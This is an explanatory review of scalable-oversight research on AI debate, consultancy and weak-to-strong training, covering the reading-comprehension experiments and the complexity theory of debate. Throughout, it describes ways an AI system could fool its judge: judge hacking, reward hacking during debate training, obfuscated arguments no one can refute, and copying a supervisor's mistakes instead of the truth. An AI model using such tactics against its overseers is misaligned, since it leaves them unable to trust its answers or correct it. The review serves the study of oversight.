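# How AI debate and weak-to-strong supervision scale beyond reading comprehension and language tasks

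## Debate, weak-to-strong training and what it means for them to scale

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. Developers today train AI models by having a person, or another model in place of a person, reward or reject their outputs, which makes the rewarded behaviour more common. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people rate the outputs, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge supplies the reward. Both methods depend on a judge who can tell good work from bad. Debate and weak-to-strong training are two proposals for cases where the judge often cannot do this.

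*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by whether a person can demonstrate them, can only judge the result, or can do neither reliably. Nobody can demonstrate a robot's backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it succeeded. When an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, a rater may unknowingly reward a wrong answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, when the people who asked for it could not reliably tell whether it follows their intentions or is safe to run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, which it can do without being truthful.

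Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdict by giving the judge an argument to read, while weak-to-strong training uses poor verdicts as they are and relies on the stronger model to learn something better from them.

### One buggy program, judged three ways

Suppose a task asks for a program that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the largest total of any unbroken run of at least one number. For the list 2, −5, 4, 1 the answer is 5, from the last two numbers. A strong model writes a short program that walks along the list, drops its running total whenever the total falls below zero, and remembers the best total so far. It sets that "best total" to zero at the start. The program works on almost every list. On −3, −1, −2 it returns 0, and the right answer is −1. The judge, a weaker model, has to accept or reject the program and does not notice the starting value. (A practised programmer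 would. Imagine the same slip somewhere in ten thousand lines.)

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes the program and defends it, and a critic reads it and agrees or disagrees. Here the critic disagrees and names the input −3, −1, −2. The proposer might answer that an empty run has a total of zero. The judge finds the words "at least one number" in the task, works through three steps of the program by hand, and rejects it. The judge can do this without understanding the whole program because the critic has already found the input to check.

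When developers train models through debate, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for eight independent votes; if six go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. This rewards the critic for finding real bugs and the proposer for writing programs without any, provided that the judge votes correctly. But if the critic invents a bug and the judge believes the claim without running the critic's example, training rewards the invention. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is known as judge hacking.

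The case for debate therefore rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters recommend a holiday destination. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of objection and reply, which continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. If both debaters have chosen their best moves, that line is evidence about all the arguments left out. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy to complexity theory, and they treat their central claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

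Consultancy removes the critic from debate. A single AI system argues for one answer before the judge, who in many versions may ask questions. The consultant defending the buggy program can show it giving correct results on a dozen mixed lists and accurately explain why it is fast. The judge finds the bug only by thinking to ask about a list with no positive numbers. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model under training is actively misleading the rater.

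That choice makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, the system argues for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues prefer this as the cleaner baseline because it differs from their debates only in lacking a critic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy, which is the usual situation for chatbot users.

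In direct answering, the judge works without any argument from the stronger system. It may solve the task itself, which here means writing its own program, or it may read and grade the proposed program. A judge can be bad at writing programs but decent at grading them, so a debate that beats the judge's own attempt may still be no better than having the judge grade the program alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, regard clearly beating direct answering as strong evidence for debate, and beating consultancy with assigned answers as much weaker evidence.

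### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training involves no argument at all. A weaker model supplies labels, and a stronger model learns from them. Suppose the task is to label programs as correct or faulty. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proceed in three steps:

1. They fine-tune a small model on examples with true labels (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on one task). This model is the weak supervisor. It labels a fresh batch of examples and gets some of them wrong.
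2. They fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling: what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The student could simply copy its supervisor, including its habit of approving programs that fail on all-negative lists. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether code works. The labels would then only need to elicit that knowledge rather than teach it.

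The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as a fraction:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the weak supervisor labels 60% of programs correctly, the student 70%, and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points available, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling model scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

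A PGR should be reported with its raw scores. With a baseline of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a PGR of 0.5 is a gain of one percentage point. The baseline and ceiling also differ between papers. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report a PGR of 45% for debate training, which amounts to about two percentage points of accuracy. Their baseline is a model trained against the judge without a critic, and their ceiling is a model trained by an automatic check against the true answer (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, RLVR). Their PGR can't be meaningfully compared with one from weak-to-strong training, because the two are fractions of different gaps.

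### Sandwiching, or how to score a supervisor

Testing whether supervision worked requires someone who knows the right answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design for this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

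Their example, borrowed from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from it without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. When they are satisfied, clinicians check how well they did. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone using a system that surpasses human experts, except that clinicians can still catch their mistakes.

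Most experiments use a cheaper version. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with a fixed answer key, and in their 2024 comparison, Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weaker models. For the buggy program, the answer key would be a set of test cases that the judge never sees. The correct answer, which the experimenters know but withhold from the judge, is called the ground truth.

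Sandwiching only works on tasks where a grader more capable than the system is available. The ceiling in weak-to-strong training has a similar limit, because measuring it requires true labels, which don't exist for a task that no human can evaluate. Bowman and colleagues hope to refine a technique on tasks with graders until it works on the first attempt across many tasks, and then extrapolate by trusting it where no grader exists.

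### Two things a judge can lack

A judge can be weaker than the system it judges for two reasons. An information gap exists when the stronger system has seen a text or fact that the judge has not. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. The debaters could reveal short verified quotations, which averaged at most 1.8% of the story per round. A capability gap exists when both see the same material and the stronger system reasons better about it. The judge of the buggy program has a capability gap, because it can see the faulty line.

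A quotation can close an information gap, at least where one passage settles the question. With a capability gap, the judge already has all the text, so the critic has to give a reason that the judge can follow, and the judge has to check it. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues called it artificial to limit judges by hiding text from them. They expect that, in the long run, people and superhuman systems will differ in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they want experiments to use gaps of those kinds.

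A capability gap between debater and judge is harder to measure than an information gap created by hiding a text from the judge. Elasky and colleagues compare how often each model solves the task alone. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, their debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves 62.5% and their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. In one of their programming pairs, the debater solves 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Both pairs count as "stronger debater, weaker judge", though the gap is 50 percentage points in the first and 8.5 in the second. The ability to solve a task is also only a proxy for the ability to spot a wrong solution, which is what a critic and a judge have to do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, rank their AI judges by public leaderboards and also test every judge on the question before the debate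 begins. Their human judges, who assess claims about subjects such as exascale computing, lack facts that the debating model probably met in its training data, so the comparison mixes a gap in information with a gap in capability.

### Four things that "scaling" can mean

Researchers use "scale" to mean at least four kinds of growth. Debate or weak-to-strong training could keep working under one kind and fail under another.

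Experimenters can easily widen the gap between judge and debater by keeping the same debaters and weakening the judge. Carro and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater throughout, with judges ranging from GPT-5.2 down to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The concern about future systems, however, is the gap between a competent judge and a system more capable than any that now exists. A tiny model may fail as a judge because it loses track of the transcript, which is weak evidence of how a careful person would fare.

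Both sides can also get stronger while the gap in general ability between them stays fixed. Developers may well work this way, since using the previous generation of a model to judge the next is, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) remark, a natural approach. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game and plots each side's skill at the game against its general ability. If the overseen system's skill rises faster than the overseer's, the overseer loses ground with each generation even though the gap in general ability stays the same, and if it rises more slowly, the overseer gains ground. Success at one gap is therefore weak evidence about a stronger pair with the same gap.

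A third quantity that can grow is the amount of training against the judge. Inference-time experiments only prompt existing models to debate, so the debaters have not practised persuading that particular judge. During training, a model makes many attempts, and behaviour that fools the judge earns reward and becomes more frequent. Kenton and colleagues keep the judge frozen while the other model trains, and they count it as reward hacking when the judge's verdicts agree less and less with the true answers. The gap in ability also widens during training, as their model starts slightly below the judge at the mathematics and soon overtakes it.

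Finally, the tasks can become longer or harder. Carro and colleagues give each debater three turns of at most 100 words, on questions with two candidate answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider research assignments that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Work of that length has many more places where a flaw could occur. It can also contain an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can feasibly locate, so the critic has no counterexample to offer. For weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues describe a related situation, easy-to-hard generalization, in which the supervisor labels the easy examples reliably but cannot label the hard ones at all.

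### Far beyond the supervisor

No one yet knows what happens when the system is far more capable than any supervisor and no expert or answer key can settle who is right. Carro and colleagues state that no current experimental set-up, including their own, fully reproduces this case. Every experiment therefore uses a stand-in, which can make a method look more or less effective than it would be in the real case.

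Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may make weak-to-strong training look more effective than it is. First, today's large models learned from text written by people, so they have already seen human-level performance on the test tasks, and weak labels may elicit it easily. Knowledge beyond the human level would have no such examples in the training text and might be harder to elicit. Second, a future system will probably have a detailed model of how people judge, including their mistakes, and could learn to reproduce those judgements instead of the truth. A large model today may not have a comparable model of a small model's mistakes, so the experiments may understate how readily a strong model would copy its supervisor.

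The theoretical arguments also don't reach far beyond human ability. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out step by step how a developer might one day use debate training to argue that an AI research agent is safe. They consider a slightly superhuman system and explicitly assume that it is not extremely superhuman.

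## What the reading-comprehension experiments showed and why they do not settle the question

Much of the early experimental evidence on debate comes from one dataset, QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!). People wrote its multiple-choice questions after reading a whole text, often a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Debate researchers favour its hard questions, which readers with unlimited time answer correctly and most readers with 45 seconds get wrong. Researchers usually keep two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

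### Two null results in 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for answers, without telling them which answers were right. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers answered the questions, with 90 seconds of access to the story for each question. They worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with both excerpts and arguments.

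The judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. About half the questions had a wrong option that two separate tests had both identified as tempting. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

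One possible explanation was that the two arguments never engaged with each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes per judgement. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% with the opening arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant, and a payment scheme that rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure did not reveal any benefit either.

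In both studies the judge could search the story. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a person who already has the source and a few highlighted passages. This is a harder test for debate than the later experiments.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a little of the final score for each extra round. Judges began with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, their opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

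Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it lied poorly. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy looks safe when the consultant lies badly, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence about a more skilled system. The comparison with human debaters also has a weakness, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy partway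 through data collection and the mix of participants changed over those months.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters with reinforcement learning, rewarding them according to how strongly the judge preferred their answers, and meanwhile trained the judge on the true answers. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

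Two details make that result less impressive. A judge that saw only the question and the two options scored about 67%, so the wording of the questions, or some memory of the stories from training, was enough to do well above the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger debaters also did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Each figure averages over the same debaters, so the gain came from training the judge on questions with known answers. A supervisor of a far more capable system would have few such questions.

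### More persuasive debaters

The best-known positive result came a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for which Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran three-round debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They made the debaters more persuasive with best-of-16 sampling, in which the debater writes 16 versions of an argument and another model, which has not read the story, picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. They tested both models and people as judges. The 21 human judges, trained and screened over several weeks, made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

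| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

(The last human figure comes from the makers of QuALITY, who tested different readers. Khan and colleagues expect it to be a lower bound for their own, more strictly filtered questions.)

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill and gave each an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players by whom they beat. Debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones, because optimisation helped consultants most when they were defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues call these results weak evidence that debaters trying only to win would end up informing the judge.

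*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested that hope by training a debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After learning from existing transcripts, the debater wrote pairs of speeches defending the same side of the same question. Each speech's score was the confidence that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was expected to have in that side by the end of the debate. A modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between outputs, then made the higher-scoring speech more probable, with a stronger effect when the scores were far apart. This stage did not use the correct answers to the questions.

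In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, but did not rise similarly when consultants were trained to persuade the same judge. They also tested a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches from two consultants who haven't seen each other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of debate's advantage over a lone consultant therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and relatively little came from the debaters refuting each other.

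### How a checked quotation helps

In one of Arnesen and colleagues' debates, two debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character called Reba on all the babies they will be able to have. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes a character called Grampa boasting of the hundred million dollars he made. The judge has not read the story but knows that both quotes are genuine.

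The judge knows that a quotation appears in the story because software has checked it. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, the program searches the story for the exact words of each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater can still misread a line or quote it out of context, but the program will mark an invented quotation as unverified.

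In debate, an opponent can supply evidence that the other side leaves out. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote lines that seem to support it and omit the line that refutes it, and the judge cannot ask for a passage she does not know exists. Khan and colleagues read every wrong human verdict and found that in 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. A debater defending the right answer has a strong incentive to present that evidence, but in 67% of the mistaken debates, that debater failed to do so and chose its quotations poorly.

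Khan and colleagues also tested the quotations and the arguments separately. Their model judge was less accurate with only the arguments than with both, and more accurate with only the quotations. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. This fits the first study of 2022, where excerpts helped human judges and arguments did not. It also fits the judges' own reports, since 81% of the 16 who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations.

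The QuALITY results are good evidence that two opposing debaters with verified quotations will find the important passages in a text the judge has not read. They are much weaker evidence that a judge can follow both sides of an argument and tell which one is sound. The judge would need that ability to evaluate a critic's objections to a faulty proof or program.

### When the judge can read the story

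If the gains come from passages that the judge lacks, they should shrink or vanish once the judge has the whole text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this on QuALITY and two other reading tasks. Every model judge did best when it read the article and answered by itself, including Gemma 7B, the weakest, which got no benefit from debate even when the article was hidden. For the stronger judges, debate recovered some of the accuracy lost when the article was hidden. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, it recovered about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one with the story.

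This is no objection to debate where the judge can't read everything, since nobody would use debate for a story the judge could read in half an hour. It does raise a difficulty for capability gaps, where the judge has all the material from the start. QuALITY is a poor test of that case, because a judge with the story already scores about 90%, which leaves little for a debate to add. The closest tests are the two 2022 studies, in which hurried judges had the text, got about a quarter of the answers wrong, and got no measurable help from arguments.

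### Debaters who knew more but did not reason better

Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking information but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. The same is true, or nearly so, of the judges in all the headline results. Michael and colleagues drew judges and debaters from the same pool of people. Radhakrishnan's judge and debaters both started from Claude 2. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which was much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model that debated.

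Khan and colleagues had also tested a judge that was less capable than the debaters but had access to the same information. Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions and did no better than when it answered alone. When GPT-4 was the judge instead, debate did worse than the best ordinary prompting method on nine of ten benchmarks. The researchers suspected that weak judges could not deliberate well enough, and noted that a judge with some knowledge of the subject could ignore the transcript. They recommended QuALITY partly because hiding the story forces the judge to depend on the debaters.

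QuALITY became the standard test partly because debate worked there with the models of the time, after it had failed elsewhere. Choosing it was a sensible way to start the research, and the researchers were open about the choice, but debate's success on QuALITY can't count as a typical result. Kenton and colleagues' broader tests, which included mathematics and code, found small or no gains over direct answering when nothing was hidden from the judge.

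Khan and colleagues expected later models to do better in such settings, so their negative results, which come from 2023 models, are also limited evidence. The results show that the benefit did not carry over automatically, but they don't rule out that it could in the future.

### What a quotation cannot settle

A string match can verify evidence only against a text that everyone accepts as the authority. A story is the authority on what happens in it, but few other subjects have such a text. Khan and colleagues state that their findings apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the check, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right.

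They expect other fields to have their own checks, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Programs fit this expectation fairly well, since the judge in the previous section could run the buggy program on −3, −1, −2. But there is no comparable check for a claim that a research plan is unlikely to work, or that a system design will be hard to maintain in five years. There is also none for knowledge that a model has absorbed from its training data and can't trace to a source, which Khan and colleagues mention as a problem for stronger models.

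The judge also has to understand the evidence once she has it. In the debate about the travelling family, she knows what babies and money are and can form her own view of what each line suggests. Any patient reader could answer the questions in the experiment, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. In the buggy program, by contrast, quoting the faulty line would not help the judge, who has already read it.

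The arguments were also short. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, and their model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues cut the number of rounds from three to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. If removing the rebuttals doesn't change accuracy, the experiment has not tested the back-and-forth the theory depends on. Rebuttals may have helped more in debates between humans. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply. Still, a few rounds about one short story leave little room for an obfuscated argument, so these experiments could hardly have shown whether debate can handle one.

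### Assigned sides and the weak baseline

All the comparisons with consultancy so far followed Michael and colleagues in assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This gives both protocols the same 50/50 starting point, but it also means that a judge who always believes the consultant will be right exactly half the time, however knowledgeable the consultant is.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. The strong model in Kenton and colleagues' study chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading tasks, so a gullible judge who always believes the consultant would score 88% without having become any better at judging. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. For this comparison, they reused the transcripts in which the assigned side matched the model's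 own answer. On the reading tasks, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate, the reverse of the ranking in the earlier studies.

In open consultancy, the judge was just as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, the judge caught many more of these errors but also rejected somewhat more right answers. Overall accuracy does not show this tradeoff. A developer who plans to use the verdicts as rewards may well accept it, since training would reinforce every error that the judge accepts.

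Michael and colleagues found that debate had a 10-point lead over a consultant who must lie half the time. This does not show that debate would beat asking a mostly accurate model for its honest best answer, but it does suggest that an opponent helps when the model is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong and whether its errors are accidents or attempts to deceive. Benchmark scores cannot predict either for a future system.

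The two-option format also helps debate because one answer is always right and one debater always has to defend it. When a system proposes a program or a research plan, every option may be faulty, so even the better-defended one may be unacceptable.

### How hard anyone tried to fool the judge

Picking the best of 16 drafts is mild optimisation compared with long training against one judge. Michael and colleagues suggested that strong dishonest strategies might exist and that their experienced human debaters might have missed them or given up too early. If so, high accuracy in the experiments would partly reflect weak debating by the dishonest side.

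Using models as debaters adds a further complication, because developers have already trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when defending the wrong answer. The team reduced this by rewording the prompts and choosing the most plausible wrong options, but some of the measured advantage of arguing for the truth may still come from a trained tendency not to lie, which a system that had learned to deceive would not have.

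The best evidence against this worry is how judges' accuracy changes as debaters become more skilled, and it is mixed. Accuracy rose with debater skill in Khan and colleagues' tournament and with Arnesen and colleagues' training. Radhakrishnan saw no strong effect, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect than Khan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues also found that choosing the best of four arguments made no substantial difference to judges' accuracy. They regard this as a mildly bad sign, since best-of-N sampling is meant to approximate training.

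In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in conversation with people. Truth had a smaller advantage when a model did the persuading than when a person did, possibly because the models were more persuasive overall. If so, the advantage could shrink further as models improve. However, the participants heard only one side, so the result bears most directly on consultancy. Debate adds an opposing side to keep truth's advantage from shrinking in this way, and the QuALITY experiments suggest that it works at the levels of skill they tested.

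### How far an information gap can stand in for expertise

The researchers who hid the story could reasonably defend that choice, because much of what separates an expert from a layperson is information. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters had to draw on a source much too large to fit in the debate, as they would for a hard scientific question. Radhakrishnan thought that gaps in capability were probably closer to the eventual problem, but that gaps in information might have similar dynamics and were easier to study with the models available in 2023.

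The defence also applies when people lack the time to read everything. A manager responsible for a large program could read every line of it but won't, so for her the program is much like the hidden story. Two systems that compete to show her the most damaging lines could help her a great deal, provided something checks that those lines are really in the program. The same is true for an auditor with a huge archive of emails or a reviewer with several hundred papers. The QuALITY results are fairly direct evidence for such cases, but the stories were only about 8,000 tokens long, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the approach works with a much larger body of evidence.

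Quotations stop protecting the judge when seeing the right passage is not enough to settle the question. There are signs of this even within QuALITY. Khan and colleagues noted that in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong, quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer, and in 14% the answer required large inferences beyond the text. The evidence for a story's tone, or for a motive that no character states, is spread over many pages. The judge has to trust a debater's account of the whole, and a dishonest debater can support a different reading with equally genuine quotations. Difficult mathematics and long research arguments contain many conclusions like this, where the judge can read every line and still not see whether together they support the conclusion.

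## What theory says about wider gaps between judge and debaters

The QuALITY experiments tested an information gap. Theorists instead study a capability gap, in which the debaters can compute vastly more than the judge, and ask which questions the judge can still decide correctly.

### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time program, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question of n symbols. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as a rough definition of a practical program.

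A polynomial-time judge can do more with an adviser than alone, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Given a completed sudoku grid, the judge only has to check the rows, columns and boxes. If a second adviser attacks the first one's answer, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a move that no reply can defeat?" Each extra round adds another layer of move and reply:

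$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

Here q is the question, the proposer chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, the critic chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula is true exactly when the proposer can win whatever the critic does. Irving and colleagues observed that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

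One of their examples, counting prime numbers, also works on a small scale. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose the proposer claims there are seven.

1. The proposer has to split the count into two halves. It claims four primes from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many.
2. The critic picks 9 to 16. The proposer now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
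3. The critic picks 13 to 16. The proposer claims that 13 is the only prime in the first pair and that the second pair also contains one.
4. The critic picks 15 and 16, and the proposer has to claim that 15 is prime.

The judge divides 15 by 3 and rejects the answer. The full argument is a tree with 16 numbers at its tips, and the debate followed one branch of four steps. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the tree has about 10³⁰ tips, but a branch has only 100 steps. The judge still only has to add and test one number. If the proposer had given the true count, the critic would have had no false half to pick.

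The critic won by choosing the false half every time. The theorem assumes this kind of optimal play, which for 10³⁰ numbers requires knowing how many primes each half contains. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. The proposer decides where to put the extra prime, so a judge who mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime can reach the wrong verdict on any range that includes 91, even if she is right about every other number. The question also has to break into parts whose answers determine the answer to the whole. Counting questions do, because the counts for the parts add up to the total. For other kinds of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise it and the other could challenge any item. They say this works perfectly when the items combine by something as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general.

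If all of these assumptions hold, a wider gap in computing power does no harm, and one fixed judge can supervise debaters of any strength. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a larger limit, the class NEXP, for debates with cross-examination. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

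A QuALITY debate hardly tests this theorem, because nobody splits the question into parts and no single step decides it. A proper test would need a long task whose steps experimenters can check. They would record how often the critic picks the false half and how often the judge errs on the step where the debate ends.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified a serious problem with the assumption of optimal play. According to Michael and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano had been running debates between people, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. Dishonest debaters could make an argument that everyone knew was wrong but nobody could refute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report that these obfuscated arguments arose naturally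 in this work, and they think debaters will probably come to use them in some settings.

Their example comes from Barnes and again concerns primes. Let x be the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that x is not prime without finding either factor. No one knows a fast way to find the factors, and RSA encryption relies on this. The proposer claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic can determine that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it picks a range, the proposer divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the critic has to guess again.

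The rules require the critic to choose one of the proposer's sub-claims, so it can't show the judge the Miller–Rabin test here, and many long arguments have no such shortcut anyway. If each of six rounds has ten sub-claims, exactly one of them false, a critic that guesses at random finds the flaw once in a million debates. Training would then reward the false argument in all the others.

Making both debaters stronger does not reliably fix this, because the proposer can base its false argument on a harder problem. Ordinary recursive debate will therefore probably reward more false arguments that no one can refute as tasks get longer and systems more capable. Experimenters could test this by giving the critic arguments it knows are wrong and measuring how often it locates the error as the arguments get longer.

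### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which the proposer has to write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called doubly efficient because the debaters need only polynomial time, rather than unlimited computing power, and the judge needs few human judgements. The obfuscated argument about x fails under these rules because the proposer would have to write out a check for every possible factor, and there are far too many.

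The drawback is that debaters can no longer skip the parts nobody disputes. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), a system that submits a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

People also don't always give the same answer to the same question, so *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of the protocol that treats each human judgement as a probability. At each step, the proposer estimates the probability of a "yes", and the critic either accepts the estimate or stops the debate. If the critic stops it, the judge samples the disputed step many times and compares the average with the estimate. The protocol requires the overall argument to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of every human answer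 changes by some small amount, the probability of the final outcome changes by at most K times that amount.

When K is large, the final answer is sensitive to small changes in the human judgements, so the judge has to measure the disputed step more precisely. The protocol uses 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, which is roughly 20 million judgements of one step even when K = 1. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than practice requires, but the number of samples grows with the square of K, so checking arguments with a large K could still take many judgements.

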